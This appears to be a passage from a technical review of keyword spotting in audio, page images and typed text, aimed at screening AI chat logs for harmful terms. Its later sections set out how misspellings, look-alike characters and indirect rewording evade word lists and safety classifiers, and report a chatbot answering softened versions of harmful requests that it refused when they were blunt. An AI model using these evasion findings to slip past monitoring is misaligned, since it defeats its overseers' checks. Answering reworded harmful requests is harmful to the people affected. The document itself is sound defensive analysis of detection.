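IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, started its Babel programme in 2011. The programme aimed to build search systems quickly for languages with little transcribed speech, such as Pashto, Tagalog and Swahili. NIST ran related evaluations from 2013 to 2016 and revealed the test language no more than four weeks before the deadline.

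*The Multi-Domain International Search on Speech 2020 ALBAYZIN Evaluation* (Tejedor, Toledano and colleagues, 2021) lists the best score from each year: 0.62 for Vietnamese, 0.58 for Tamil, 0.65 for Swahili and 0.87 for Georgian. The Georgian score is higher than BBN's for English in 2006, so a shortage of data does not rule out a good search. In a later NIST evaluation, in 2017, the published score was 0.57 for languages with little data. It was below zero for the radio-like speech of public-safety communications, which means that the penalty for false alarms was greater than the credit for hits.

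A company whose assistant speaks dozens of languages should therefore expect a spoken-word search to miss much more in some languages than in others. If it compared harm rates between languages by counting hits, the results would partly reflect how well the recogniser for each language works.

### Neural systems since 2023

Yusuf and colleagues tested their typed-query system on Babel recordings in Pashto, Turkish and Zulu, with ten hours of transcribed speech per language. For words that occurred in the training data, it scored 0.26 on average, against 0.40 for a search based on a speech recogniser. For other words the two were about equal, at 0.22 and 0.21. Combining their results raised the scores to 0.43 and 0.29, so each system found words that the other missed.

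Storage is a weakness of this design. Each stored vector has 400 numbers, and at four bytes per number the vectors take up about 144 MB per hour of audio. Yusuf and colleagues say that keeping the vectors in memory becomes impractical beyond a few hundred hours. BBN's index for the same amount of audio would be less than a hundredth of the size.

In *Written Term Detection Improves Spoken Term Detection*, Yusuf and Saraçlar (2024) trained a similar system on written sentences as well as speech, which raised the average score over five Babel languages from 0.36 to 0.395. On Turkish news broadcasts, the system scored 0.90 after training on ten hours of news and a larger amount of news text. It scored only 0.26 on Turkish phone calls, so a good score on one kind of recording does not reliably predict the score on another. Yusuf and Saraçlar still describe recogniser-based search as more accurate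 and more efficient.

In 2025, work on searching with a spoken sample moved further from dynamic time warping. *BEST-STD 2.0* (Singh, Arora and Demuynck, 2025) converts speech into tokens, which are codes for short pieces of sound, so that fast text-search methods can find similar sequences. The researchers searched about 100 hours of audiobooks. With faint background noise, the system scored 0.77 on terms that had occurred in its training data and 0.68 on terms that had not. These are best-case figures, because the researchers report the score at whichever threshold turned out best.

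Good results on audiobooks have not always carried over to other recordings. One neural system that searched with spoken samples had done well in tests on audiobooks, where it compared pairs of words that had already been cut out. In the 2020 Spanish evaluation, it searched workshop talks, television and parliamentary debates, and none of its versions could have scored more than about 0.03 at any threshold. At the threshold actually used, one version scored −394 on the workshop talks, which works out to one false alarm every two and a half seconds for each search term.

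*CORD-KWS* (September 2026) reports an equal error rate of 0.57% for a small typed-query model. The test pairs each combine a written phrase with a recording, and at the chosen threshold the model wrongly accepts 0.57% of the pairs that don't match and wrongly rejects 0.57% of those that do. An archive contains far more chances for error than a list of pairs does. If the model checked each second of audio separately and wrongly accepted 0.57% of them, it would raise about 20 false alarms per hour of audio for every listed term. On harder pairs, in which the phrases sound alike, the error rate was 11.46%. An archive search would need a much stricter threshold, so it would miss more words.

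### Rare words, short words and poor recordings

New slang and the names of drugs or chemicals are among the terms safety teams most want to find, but they are also the most likely to be missing from a recogniser's vocabulary. Wallace and colleagues cite an out-of-vocabulary rate of 12–15% for queries typed into practical speech search engines. A traditional recogniser can only output words in its vocabulary, so it replaces any other word with ones that sound similar.

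BBN guessed the pronunciation of unknown words and searched for similar phone sequences. In Mandarin, the correct detections did not outweigh the false alarms at any setting, so the system reported nothing for those terms. Many current recognisers build words from letters or fragments, so in principle they can recognise unknown words. But as Tejedor and colleagues point out in the Spanish evaluation, developers usually add a language model that favours familiar words, which brings back part of the problem.

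Barreiros and colleagues measured how many listed terms were transcribed correctly by Whisper, a widely used speech recogniser. Plain transcription recovered 40% of the listed terms in a set of Chinese recordings, 53% in English research talks and 71% in medical consultations. Adding keyword spotting raised the share in the Chinese set to 71%, using a list of only 400 terms. With the list of 16,062 medical terms, the share barely changed, and errors in the transcript as a whole increased. The long list included many common words that only interfered with recognition, so a short, carefully chosen list would probably be more useful.

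Short words are hard for every method, because they have few sounds to match and those sounds often occur inside other words. Wallace and colleagues found much better performance on two-word terms than on single words. Yusuf and colleagues' neural system did better than the recogniser-based search on queries longer than 15 letters, but worse on short ones. Some tests leave out the shortest words. Tejedor and colleagues' 2012 comparison used only words of more than four phones, which would exclude "gun", "bomb" and "meth".

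Noise lowers detection even in systems trained to cope with it. Singh and colleagues' score of 0.77 fell to 0.58 when the noise was louder than the speech, and to 0.45 when they added echo. For terms absent from the training data, the corresponding scores were 0.51 and 0.40.

Speech recognisers can leave out whispered words, and someone discussing a crime might well whisper. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), a study of live dictation, found that four recognisers left out between 26% and 32% of whispered words, while the others it tested left out at most 3%. In one of the four, most of the loss came from a separate program that removes silence before recognition starts. Relaxing its settings cut the missing words from 32% to 6%. Many spotting systems also remove apparent silence first, and later stages can't recover any words removed with it.

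The effect of accents is less clear because few of these tests report results by accent. *Keyword Spotting with Hyper-Matched Filters for Small Footprint Devices* (2025) reports that its typed-query model also works on speech from non-native speakers, but that model is meant for small devices rather than archives. Foreign words are a better-documented weakness. In the Spanish evaluation, the best recogniser-based systems scored about 0.26 on Spanish words in television programmes and 0.07 on foreign ones.

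### False alarms from a long list

NIST's scores are averages per term, but a safety team would search for many terms at once. Tejedor and colleagues published the miss and false-alarm rates behind their Spanish scores, which can be used to estimate the results of searching for a long list of terms. On parliamentary debates, the best system missed 46% of occurrences and raised about 0.07 false alarms per term per hour. On workshop talks, it missed 49% and raised about 0.25.

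At those rates, a list of 500 such terms would produce about 36 false alarms per hour on the debates and 126 on the talks, or about 3 and 10 in a five-minute conversation. The list would flag almost every harmless conversation, far more than the 1% assumed in the worked example on screening.

A system with 500 terms could keep to 1% only if each term raised no more than one false alarm in about 4,200 hours of audio, a rate about 300 times lower than on the debates. The 2006 NIST test could not have shown whether a system was that good. With three hours of English calls and about 1,000 terms, such a system would have raised less than one false alarm in the whole test.

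The Spanish systems had little training data, and a modern recogniser would do better. Unusual chemical names would probably also raise fewer false alarms than the test terms did. A stricter threshold would remove more false alarms, but it would also miss more real occurrences. Another option is to run a good recogniser on ten seconds of audio around each hit. At the rate found on the debates, that would mean transcribing about a tenth of the archive. However, the recogniser would reject some correct hits, particularly on the rare words it tends to get wrong.

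## Tests on scanned pages and screenshots

A search of text extracted from page images, like a search of speech transcripts, fails wherever the recogniser picked the wrong word. Researchers have tested solutions mostly on old manuscripts. In the registers of the French royal Chancery (1302–1483), a search of automatic transcripts found 70% of the lines that contained a given word. A search that also used the recogniser's other guesses could find 85%. Most images in AI logs are probably screenshots and typed documents, which are much easier to read, so the recogniser would make fewer mistakes and its other guesses would be needed less often.

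### Matching pictures of words

*Retrieval of Handwritten Historical Document Images* (Rath, 2005) describes the original form of word spotting, which Manmatha and colleagues proposed in the 1990s. Software cuts each page into pictures of single words, measures how much the pictures differ, and groups the similar ones. Ideally, each group contains every copy of one word. A person then labels each interesting group, and the labels become an index like the one at the back of a book.

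Rath compares two pictures using dynamic time warping, with the same recurrence as in speech but columns of pixels in place of moments in time. The measurements for each column include the amount of ink and the positions of the writing's upper and lower edges. The alignment can't deviate more than 15 columns from a straight match, which stops the software from stretching one small stroke across most of another word.

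Comparing every pair takes a lot of computation. One collection that Rath uses to illustrate word frequencies has 21,324 words, which form about 227 million pairs. Rath also tried a shortcut that describes each picture with a short, fixed-length list of numbers. In a 20-page test of this kind of description, the closest labelled picture showed the wrong word 48% of the time, even at the best setting.

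Rath suggests labelling words of middling frequency, because the most common words carry little information about a text and the rarest are often incidental. This suits a safety team poorly, since it may be looking for the name of a poison that appears once in a million pages. But grouping needs no word list, so it could find a recurring term that nobody had thought of. In typed logs, counting words would find such terms with far less computation.

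Searching with a sample picture is still useful when the target can't be typed. In *iDocV2*, Saavedra, Stears and colleagues (2026) search historical documents for graphical patterns instead of words. They report that earlier systems reached a precision of at most 0.494 and took up to seven seconds per search, and that their own system is similarly accurate at ten times the speed. A safety team might use such a system to look for an extremist group's emblem in uploaded images.

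### Matching typed words to pictures

Rath also built a system that accepts typed queries by treating pictures of words as if they were in a foreign language. The method comes from research on using queries in one language to find documents in another. The system takes 27 measurements of each picture, divides the range of each measurement into 19 overlapping intervals, and gives each interval its own token, for a vocabulary of 513 tokens. It learns from labelled pages which tokens tend to accompany which words, and can then use a typed word to retrieve unlabelled pictures.

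Later systems represent typed words and pictures of words as vectors in the same space. In a well-known design that Almazán and colleagues published in 2014, the software turns a typed word into a list of which letters occur in which part of the word. It also learns to predict that list from a picture, so it can compare word and picture directly, even for a word that never appeared in training. But the design needs pages already cut into single words, and software can't reliably find the gaps between words in most old manuscripts. *A Probabilistic Framework for Lexicon-based Keyword Spotting in Handwritten Text Images* (Vidal, Toselli and Puigcerver, 2021) leaves this design out of its comparisons for that reason.

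*MSTAR* (2025) compares a typed word with a whole image, such as a photograph of a street sign, and needs no boxes drawn around words, even in training. It did worse than an earlier system on a test set with extremely small text. That could be a problem for screenshots of a whole desktop, where much of the text is small.

### Storing every likely reading

As described in *Open Set Classification of Untranscribed Handwritten Documents* (2022), a probabilistic index stores everything on the page that is likely enough to be a word, with its position and probability, so nobody has to choose the keywords before building it.

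Vidal and colleagues give the formula for these probabilities. For a line of writing *x* and a word *v*, the probability that the line contains the word is

*P*(*R* | *x*, *v*) = Σ *P*(*w* | *x*), summed over every possible transcript *w* that contains *v*

*R* stands for "relevant", meaning that the line contains the word. Suppose a recogniser gives a line a 40% chance of reading "the matter of fast", 35% for "the matter of fact" and 25% for "the matters of fact". The probability that the line contains "fact" is then 60%. A transcript would keep only the most likely reading, "the matter of fast", so a search for "fact" would miss the line.

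A line has so many possible transcripts that the exact sum takes a lot of computation. Vidal and colleagues therefore calculate, for each horizontal position *i*, the probability that the word covers that position, and take the highest value on the line:

*P*(*R* | *x*, *v*) ≈ max *P*(*v* | *x*, *i*) over all positions *i*

On a small set of papers by the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, the shortcut gave practically the exact answer for more than 99.5% of the lines and words tested.

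*Indexing and Searching of Manuscript Collections* (Toselli and Vidal, 2018) shows part of the index for one Bentham page. The left column below is a guess at the true word, based on the surrounding text.

| Probable word on the page | Some of the stored readings |
|---|---|
| matters | MATTERS 0.989, MATTER 0.011 |
| fact (first mention) | FACT 0.999 |
| law | LAM 0.407, BIMR 0.175, LAW 0.032 |
| fact (second mention) | FAST 0.367, FAR 0.186, FACT 0.017 |

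With a threshold of 0.5, a search for "fact" finds the first mention but misses the second. Lowering the threshold to 0.015 finds both. At 0.01, a search for "matter" also returns the line that actually contains "matters". The recogniser can give that false reading such a low score partly because it uses neighbouring words, and "it matter not" is an unlikely phrase.

This version of the index stores any likely string of letters, even a non-word such as "BIMR", so a searcher can look for a new slang term or an unusual chemical name that is in no dictionary. The 2021 experiments by Vidal and colleagues instead used a fixed vocabulary and took every query from it, so they did not test how well the system handles unfamiliar words.

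Probabilities also make it easier to choose a threshold. Flagging a line with probability *p* is worthwhile if *p* times the loss from a miss is greater than (1 − *p*) times the loss from a false alarm. If a miss causes 99 times as much loss as a false alarm, the threshold should be 0.01.

An operator can also add up the probabilities to estimate how often a word occurs, including mentions below the threshold. Toselli and Vidal use this method to estimate that the Bentham papers contain about 25 million words. If the probabilities were accurate, such an estimate would help a safety team measure the detection rate without reading unflagged pages.

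### Whether spotting avoids recognition

Giotis and colleagues call word spotting "recognition-free", but Vidal and colleagues argue that every spotter recognises words, whether or not its designers call it that. To decide whether a box on the page contains a certain word, a spotter has to estimate the word's probability given the image in the box. A word recogniser estimates the same probability for every word in its vocabulary and picks the most probable one.

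Picture matching looks like an exception, since it produces distances instead of probabilities. But Vidal and colleagues point out that distances can be converted. If *d*(*v*, *b*) is the distance between word *v* and the picture in box *b*, then

*P*(*v* | *b*) ≈ exp(−*d*(*v*, *b*)) ÷ Σ exp(−*d*(*u*, *b*)), summed over a set of candidate words *u*

Many systems leave out the division. Their scores may still rank the results for one word correctly, but a score for "bomb" can't be compared with one for "ricin", so each listed term may need its own threshold.

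The argument shows that a spotter makes the same kind of decision as a recogniser, but not that it needs a model trained on letters. Rath's software groups pictures without using spelling, and a person supplies the labels. The case for trained recognisers depends on experiments, which strongly favour them.

These experiments measure average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that averages precision over all levels of recall. On 20 pages of George Washington's letters, where the handwriting is fairly uniform, dynamic time warping scored 0.48 in an earlier study and the recogniser-based method of Vidal and colleagues scored 0.91. On modern English handwriting by 657 people, dynamic time warping scored 0.02 and the recogniser-based method scored 0.89. The test conditions differed somewhat, but hardly enough to explain the gap. Users' handwritten notes also come from many different people, so matching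 them against a sample picture, as dynamic time warping does, would probably fail.

The search is recognition-free only in the sense that it doesn't need a finished transcript, but it still needs most of the computation for recognition. Vidal (2017) says in *Advances in Handwritten Keyword Indexing and Search Technologies* that the group uses full handwriting recognisers to calculate the probabilities. A summary of the Chancery project, *Handwritten Text Recognition, Keyword Indexing, and Plain Text Search in Medieval Manuscripts*, also describes the work as handwriting recognition. A probabilistic index is therefore close to the lattice search used for speech.

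### What the extra readings add

Vidal and colleagues compared their index with a search of the recogniser's single best transcript. On the Bentham papers, with 350 training pages and 33 test pages, average precision rose from 0.763 with the transcript to 0.914 with the index. On a 17th-century Spanish book about plants, with 224 training pages and 607 test pages, it rose from 0.794 to 0.924. The recogniser got about a fifth of the words wrong in both collections, so there were many errors that other readings could have corrected.

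The index is larger than the transcript, with about 72 entries per line of the Bentham papers compared with 8. Most of the unlikely readings can be left out, though. With an older type of recogniser, cutting the index from 336 entries per line to 71 lowered the score only from 0.910 to 0.907.

Average precision exaggerates the practical benefit of keyword spotting over searching a transcript. A transcript search has no threshold to lower, so it has only one combination of precision and recall. Its average precision is the product of the two, with nothing added for higher levels of recall.

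In *Preparatory KWS Experiments for Large-Scale Indexing of a Vast Medieval Manuscript Collection*, Bluche, Hamel and colleagues trained a recogniser on 341 royal acts from the Chancery collection and tested it on 95 others with 6,506 search words. Searching the transcript gave an average precision of 0.581 and a recall of 69.8%, which implies a precision of about 83%. Searching the index gave an average precision of 0.750, and recall could rise to 85.4% before precision fell below 10%.

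Suppose 1,000 lines contain the words on a list. A search of the transcripts would return about 840 lines, 698 of them correct. The index at its lowest useful threshold would return up to 8,540 lines, 854 of them correct. Finding the 156 extra correct lines would therefore mean reading up to 7,700 more lines, or about 49 for each one. This might be worthwhile for a short list of very serious terms, but probably not for a long list of common ones.

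The same experiments also tested abbreviations. In a sample of the acts, scribes had abbreviated 22% of the words in French lines and 59% of those in Latin lines. The training transcripts gave the words in full, and the recogniser learned to match the abbreviations to them. Searches for the full forms of 244 abbreviated words scored 0.838, compared with 0.750 for all words. Bluche and colleagues attribute the higher score to the number of training examples, which averaged 110 for each abbreviated word and 6 for each ordinary one. A recogniser could presumably learn common drug abbreviations in the same way, but not a newly invented code word.

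A model of which letters usually follow one another also made a large difference, raising the index's score from 0.618 to 0.750. It would probably help less with a chemical name whose letter sequences are rare in ordinary text.

### Whole archives

The researchers then indexed entire collections. In the table, the figures for church and civil records from Passau, Germany, come from Toselli and Vidal (2017), in *Keyword Spotting in Large Scale Documents*, and the rest come from their 2018 talk.

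| Collection | Pages | Training material | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| French royal Chancery | 67,413 | 341 acts | 0.75 |
| Bentham papers | 89,911 | 155 pages | 0.79 |
| Spanish theatre manuscripts | 36,010 | cross-validation on 286 pages | 0.80 |
| Passau records | 26,000 | 200 pages | 0.69 |

The accuracy figures come from small test sets, not from the whole collections. The Chancery index held 266 million entries in 14 GB, compared with 225 GB for the images. A typical search took a tenth of a second, and the search engine needed 74 GB of memory.

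The Bentham papers scored 0.79 here but 0.914 in the experiments by Vidal and colleagues. Those experiments used pages that the researchers call relatively simple and gave the system the correct position of every line. The training data and the type of index also differed, so the page selection may not explain the whole difference. In ordinary use, software has to find the lines itself. Vidal warns that it sometimes leaves whole pages out of the index, and lowering the threshold can't recover them.

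In another example from Vidal, a stricter threshold gives about 90% precision and 70% recall on 16th-century birth records from Vienna, so the search misses about 30% of the lines containing the search word. Vidal expected names to do better than this average, which includes many short words that people rarely search for, but had not yet tested this properly.

Accuracy drops further when the handwriting is new to the recogniser. A system trained on 50 pages of Jane Austen's early notebooks scored 0.81 on other pages from those notebooks, while one trained only on the Bentham papers scored 0.71. An AI company's situation is closer to the second case, because it can't collect training pages from each user.

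Vidal argues that an average precision as low as 0.5 would still be very useful, because the alternative was to look through thousands of pages by eye. Full automatic transcription is now another option, on a scale that the earlier researchers considered out of reach. A Medievalists.net article, *32000 medieval manuscripts transcribed using ai* (2026), reports that a project led by researchers at Inria, the French computing institute, transcribed 32,763 medieval manuscripts in four months. Automatic transcripts of such material still contain errors.

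### Screenshots and photographed notes

*OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026) uses "text spotting" in a newer sense, to mean finding and transcribing every word in an image rather than looking for a few chosen words. OvisOCR3 can also produce plain text from screenshots, scans and handwritten notes. It is instructed not to correct the original, which helps a safety search because a silent correction could turn an unusual term into an ordinary word. *HunyuanOCR Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar model and tests it on 900 images, with separate categories for screen captures, game screenshots and handwriting.

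A probabilistic index adds little for clear screenshots. If a recogniser reads 99% of listed terms correctly, a plain search of its transcript finds 99% of them, so even a perfect index could gain only one percentage point. Replacing letters with look-alikes from another alphabet is also less likely to hide a word in an image, because the recogniser will probably transcribe them as the ordinary letters.

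However, typed text is not always easier than handwriting for these models to read. *PaddleOCR-VL-1.6* (2026) reports HunyuanOCR's scores on a test that requires both finding and transcribing the text. The model scored 76.65 on English handwriting, 59.56 on English print and 44.19 on tables. These scores suggest that a crowded spreadsheet could be harder to read than a neat handwritten note, but they don't show that a given word is harder to read in print, because the printed pages may have contained more words or smaller type.

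Photographs of handwritten notes are the closest match to the archive tests. Current readers were probably trained on far more varied handwriting than the 155 or 350 pages used for the Bentham papers, so the old miss rates are likely too high for them. Keeping several possible readings in the index could still help when a photo is blurred or the handwriting is poor. A company could do this only for images that are difficult for its reader, rather than for every screenshot.

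### Searching page images without reading them

Some newer systems search page images without producing any text. The simplest turn each page into a single vector, but *Unbalanced Optimal Transport for Efficient Visual Document Retrieval* (2026) notes that one vector often lacks the detail needed for precise matching. Others store a vector for each small patch of the page. As *Beyond Bag-of-Patches* (2026) explains, they compare every piece of the typed query with the patches and use the best match for each. If **q** is the vector for a piece of the query and **p** the vector for a patch, the page's score is

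score = Σ max (**q** · **p**), with the maximum taken over patches and the sum over pieces of the query

Taking the best patch resembles the shortcut in probabilistic indexing, but these systems learn to find pages relevant to a query, so the score is not the probability that a word is on the page. A page about poisons made from castor beans might score high for "ricin" without containing the word, which would help find reworded content. A screenshot with "ricin" in one small browser tab might score low.

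IBM Research's *Granite Embedding Vision R2* (2026) processes about 35 pages a second on one high-end graphics processor and stores about 600 vectors per page. At those rates, 100 million screenshots would take 33 days on one processor and produce 60 billion vectors. At 256 bytes each, the vectors would fill about 15 terabytes, roughly fifty times as much as plain text at 3 kilobytes a page. The model averages 0.721 on eight benchmarks of how well it ranks pages by relevance, where 1 is a perfect ranking. These scores don't show how often the model would find a page because of a single word.

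Searching page images has often worked better than searching text, but for reasons that may not apply to a word list. *PULSAR* (2026) describes an image-based system covering about 2.4 million company pages, which replaced one based on extracted text and written descriptions of figures. The new system's answers contained more than twice as many of the required facts. Images sharper than 150 dots per inch did not improve its results, though they might well help a search for one word in small print. In *TextlessRAG* (2025), image search clearly beat three kinds of text search, but the text came from Tesseract, a much older text-recognition program, and some of the information was in charts and tables.

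An operator can use text search and image search together. *VisDocAgentBench* (2026), a test of document search on 2,375 page images, includes a method that combines a keyword search and a vector search of the extracted text. The method gives each page 1 ÷ (60 + rank) points from each search and adds them up. A page that comes first in one search and 500th in the other gets 0.018 points, more than the 0.0125 for a page that comes 100th in both. The same rule could combine a word search of screenshot text with an image search, so that a screenshot containing an exact listed term would rank high even if the image search ranked it low.

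## Controlled tests of misspelled and reworded text

Typed messages don't need speech recognition, so a string search finds every exact copy of a listed term. It can still miss misspelled or reworded text. Software can reverse many spelling changes, but tolerating altered letters doesn't help when the writer has replaced the listed term with different words.

### Approximate matching

Approximate matching is string search that tolerates a set number of character differences. The usual measure is edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one string into another. The misspelling "invoce" is one change from "invoice" because it lacks the second i, and "1nv01ce" is three changes away because digits replace three letters.

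The calculation resembles the time-warping recurrence used for speech. Let *E*(*i*, *j*) be the edit distance between the first *i* characters of the listed term and the first *j* characters of the typed word. Then

*E*(*i*, *j*) = min{ *E*(*i* − 1, *j*) + 1, *E*(*i*, *j* − 1) + 1, *E*(*i* − 1, *j* − 1) + *c* }

where *c* is 0 if the two characters at those positions are the same and 1 if they differ. The three options allow for a missing character, an extra one, and one that the user kept or replaced. Swapping two neighbouring letters counts as two changes unless the software has a special rule for swaps.

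A search for "invoice" with a tolerance of three changes catches "1nv01ce", but also "voice", "invoke", "advice" and "device". Short words produce false matches even with a tolerance of one, since "tax" then matches "tap", "wax", "fax" and "taxi". Replacing one letter of a three-letter word can produce 75 different strings, or one in 234 of all possible three-letter strings. For a seven-letter word it can produce 175, or one in 46 million of all possible seven-letter strings. Real words aren't random strings, but short ones still have far more similarly spelled words than long ones do. A sensible search would therefore allow no changes in words of three or four letters, but it would then miss altered spellings of "gun", "bomb" and "meth".

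Character normalisation avoids some of these false alarms. Before searching, the software removes accents and replaces look-alike characters with ordinary letters, so that "1nv01ce" becomes "invoice" and matches exactly. The search then needs no tolerance for misspellings, so "device" no longer matches. But the software's table has to include the substitution. Some symbols, such as 1, can stand for more than one letter (i or l), so the software may have to try both. Deleting spaces repairs "i n v o i c e", but it also makes "a problem in voice chat" match "invoice".

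Another method compares character n-grams, which are short overlapping runs of letters. The three-letter runs in "invoice" are inv, nvo, voi, oic and ice. "Invoice" and the misspelling "invoce" have seven different runs in total and share two, for a score of 2 ÷ 7, or 0.29. "Voice" is a different word, but it scores 0.6 and so looks like a better match than the misspelling. "1nv01ce" shares no runs with "invoice" and scores zero. N-grams are useful for finding candidates quickly in a large index, but edit distance is better for the final decision.

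Sound-based codes group words by pronunciation. Soundex, an old code for matching surnames, keeps the first letter and turns the following consonants into digits, using the same digit for similar sounds. "Invoice", "invoce" and "invoyse" all become I512, but so does "invoke". Soundex can't handle "1nv01ce" until normalisation has restored the letters.

An operator could check each distinct spelling in the archive once instead of checking every message. A language model could review the spellings close to "invoice", keep "invoce" and discard "device", and an exact search could then use the approved list. *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter* (2025) tested whether several language models could give the standard spelling of unconventional variants, and all of them did well, which is some reason to think this would work. The test used isolated words, though, and some altered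 spellings are real words that can be recognized as alterations only from context.

### Miss rates for altered spelling

People misspell words both by accident and to get past filters. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025) lists content moderation and spam filtering among the uses where deliberate misspelling matters most. The best-known test of its effect is *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020), a set of short English sentences for finding specific weaknesses in hate speech detectors. The researchers chose the weaknesses by reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 employees of organisations that work on online hate. They wrote 29 tests with 3,728 sentences, 2,563 of them hateful. Five annotators checked each sentence, and the researchers removed those on which fewer than four agreed with the intended label.

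The table shows the share of hateful sentences that each of three detectors missed. Two are versions of BERT, an early language model, trained on different sets of labelled tweets. The third is Perspective, a moderation service from Google's Jigsaw unit.

| Type of sentence | BERT, first version | BERT, second version | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hatred stated outright, normal spelling | 11% | 9% | 1% |
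| Neighbouring letters swapped | 30% | 41% | 11% |
| Letter missing | 41% | 52% | 26% |
| Space between words missing | 32% | 49% | 20% |
| Spaces added inside a word | 56% | 62% | 26% |
| Digits in place of letters | 52% | 56% | 32% |

The rows use different sentences, so the differences between them aren't due to spelling alone. A fourth detector, SiftNinja, missed 91% of all the hateful sentences, so its results on altered spelling are not very informative.

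None of these detectors is a word list. An exact string search would miss every sentence whose only listed term had been changed. Approximate matching that allowed one character of difference would catch most missing letters, and normalisation would catch most digits substituted for letters. A string search that used both might do better than the detectors of 2020 on this narrow problem.

Some newer language models perform much better. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) reports HateCheck results for three models, averaged over several definitions of hate speech. Llama-3 missed 6% of the sentences with digits and 8% of those with added spaces. Mistral missed 27% and 33%, and Flan-T5 missed 22% and 25%.

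*Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (Shukla, Chong and colleagues, 2025) audited AutoMod, the tool that the streaming site Twitch provides for moderating live chat. AutoMod uses machine learning, but the audit found that it depends heavily on slurs, which makes it behave more like a word list. The researchers took 50 offensive expressions and had GPT-4o alter each in six ways, such as adding punctuation or changing the spelling. AutoMod caught all of the originals, but for some types of change it caught as few as 4% of the altered versions. It caught nearly every altered form of certain very common slurs, which suggests that Twitch or its model already accounted for the usual disguises of those slurs.

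Tests in non-Latin scripts need to alter text differently. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten languages and has separate spelling tests for Arabic and Mandarin, since swapping or dropping Latin letters has no direct equivalent in Chinese characters. In *SinoGlyphBench* (2026), altering the form of Chinese characters lowered the moderation accuracy of 12 language models by an average of about six percentage points. This loss is small compared with that of an exact search, which would miss every altered term unless its normalisation table included the replacement characters.

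### Searching by appearance or sound

Replacing a letter with a lookalike from another alphabet leaves a word looking almost the same, so matching by appearance should be less affected by such changes. Arigala, Gundluru and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Pixel-KWS*, using a system that searches speech for typed keywords. They built two versions that differ only in whether they identify each typed letter by its character code or by a 16-by-16-pixel picture of it. They then changed the spelling of the keywords but not the audio. The table gives the error rate on pairs of similar-sounding phrases, at the threshold where wrong acceptances and wrong rejections are equally common.

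| Spelling of the typed keyword | Character codes | Pictures of letters |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| Look-alike letters from other alphabets | 40.9% | 20.8% |
| Digits in place of letters | 36.0% | 31.7% |

These results are from tests that made every possible replacement, which changed 67% of all characters in the look-alike test and 42% in the digit test. Using pictures instead of character codes halved the error rate for look-alikes but made little difference for digits, because a 1 looks different from an i. On easier pairs, whose phrases sound different, look-alikes raised the error rate to only 2.7% with pictures, compared with 25.7% with character codes.

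This is indirect evidence about screening, because in an AI log the altered text would be in the message, not the query. It still suggests that comparing images of typed words could catch look-alike characters missing from a normalisation table. For characters already in the table, normalisation works as well and takes far less computation.

A simpler advantage of search by sound is that spoken messages have no spelling to alter. It might also help with typed messages, but nobody appears to have tested it on altered text. Software could work out how each typed word would be pronounced and compare the sounds. This should catch respellings that keep the pronunciation, such as "fone" for "phone". It would probably fail on "1nv01ce", which a speech program might read out as a string of letters and digits.

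### When the listed term is absent

Correcting misspellings does not help find messages that avoid the listed term altogether. If the term is "invoice", a user could write "bill", the German "Rechnung" or "the paperwork for that job", or could ask indirectly, "What should I send a client who hasn't paid me yet?" Another user might get help with an invoice without mentioning one, by asking in separate messages how to list hours worked, how to add tax and where to put bank details. A spelling tolerance wide enough to match "bill" to "invoice" would also match a large part of the dictionary.

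Shukla and colleagues sent AutoMod more than 107,000 comments from four research collections of hateful and harmless text. At its strictest setting, it caught 22% of the hateful comments. On the two collections made up largely of implicit hate, which relies on insinuation and stereotypes, it caught 6% and 7%. The researchers also tested 110 offensive comments that contained no slurs and that AutoMod had missed. When they replaced the group names with slurs for those groups, AutoMod caught all 110.

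The audit also gives a rough estimate of term coverage. The researchers found no profanity in 89.8% of the comments that AutoMod missed. Even if every comment it caught contained profanity, only about 30% of the hateful comments would have contained any, and a perfect search for every swear word would have missed about 70%. That 30% is half the term coverage of 60% assumed in the worked example on screening. The proportion would be different in ordinary chat, partly because two of the four collections were chosen for their implicit hate.

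Commercial moderation services also miss more implicit hate than explicit hate. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) compares five services on several collections of text. The services missed between 33% and 75% of the implicit hate in a collection called ToxiGen, but only 2% to 28% of the explicit hate in a set of online comments. The comparison is complicated because the services differ in strictness. Google's missed few explicit comments but also flagged 58% of the harmless ones. Amazon's results are easier to interpret because it wrongly flagged about 7% of harmless text in both collections. It missed 52% of the implicit hate and 8% of the explicit hate. The collections also differ in length and origin. The explicit comments were longer, at 48 words on average, which gave a detector more evidence, and the ToxiGen examples were generated by software.

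### Tests on reworded chatbot requests

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) avoids most of these complications by comparing different wordings of the same requests. It takes 647 harmful requests from three public test sets and presents each in indirect, direct and blunt versions. A language model wrote the versions that didn't already exist, with instructions to avoid explicit harm vocabulary in the indirect ones. That model and a second one then checked that the request was the same in every version. Two people examined a sample of 100 and agreed that the request had stayed the same in at least 97% of cases.

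The table shows the share of requests that each of four detectors missed when its threshold was set to flag 1% of ordinary chatbot prompts.

| Detector | Indirect | Direct | Blunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 85% | 23% | 6% |
| Qwen3Guard | 60% | 11% | 1% |
| WildGuard | 46% | 12% | 1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 41% | 26% | 24% |

Indirect requests can still draw harmful answers, so a detector that lets them pass can miss harmful content. Karne found 344 requests that the chatbot Gemma 4 refused when they were blunt but answered when they were softer. For 297 of them, two automatic graders both rated at least one answer harmful when they judged it against the original request.

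Karne did not test a word list, which would presumably miss nearly all of the indirect requests because they were written to avoid the words on such a list. The experiment therefore can't show how much a word list would miss in real traffic, since that depends on how many people write this way. It does show that a trained classifier doesn't fully solve the problem of rewording, because even the best of the four missed about two in five indirect requests.

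Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) tested a classifier that uses only the words in a prompt in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*. It gives each word and pair of words a weight learned from 4,000 labelled prompts, with more importance for rarer ones, and adds up the weights. This is more flexible than a word list because a harmless word elsewhere in the prompt can offset a suspicious one. On new prompts similar to its training data, the classifier ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one 96% to 98% of the time. On reworded prompts, it did so only 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

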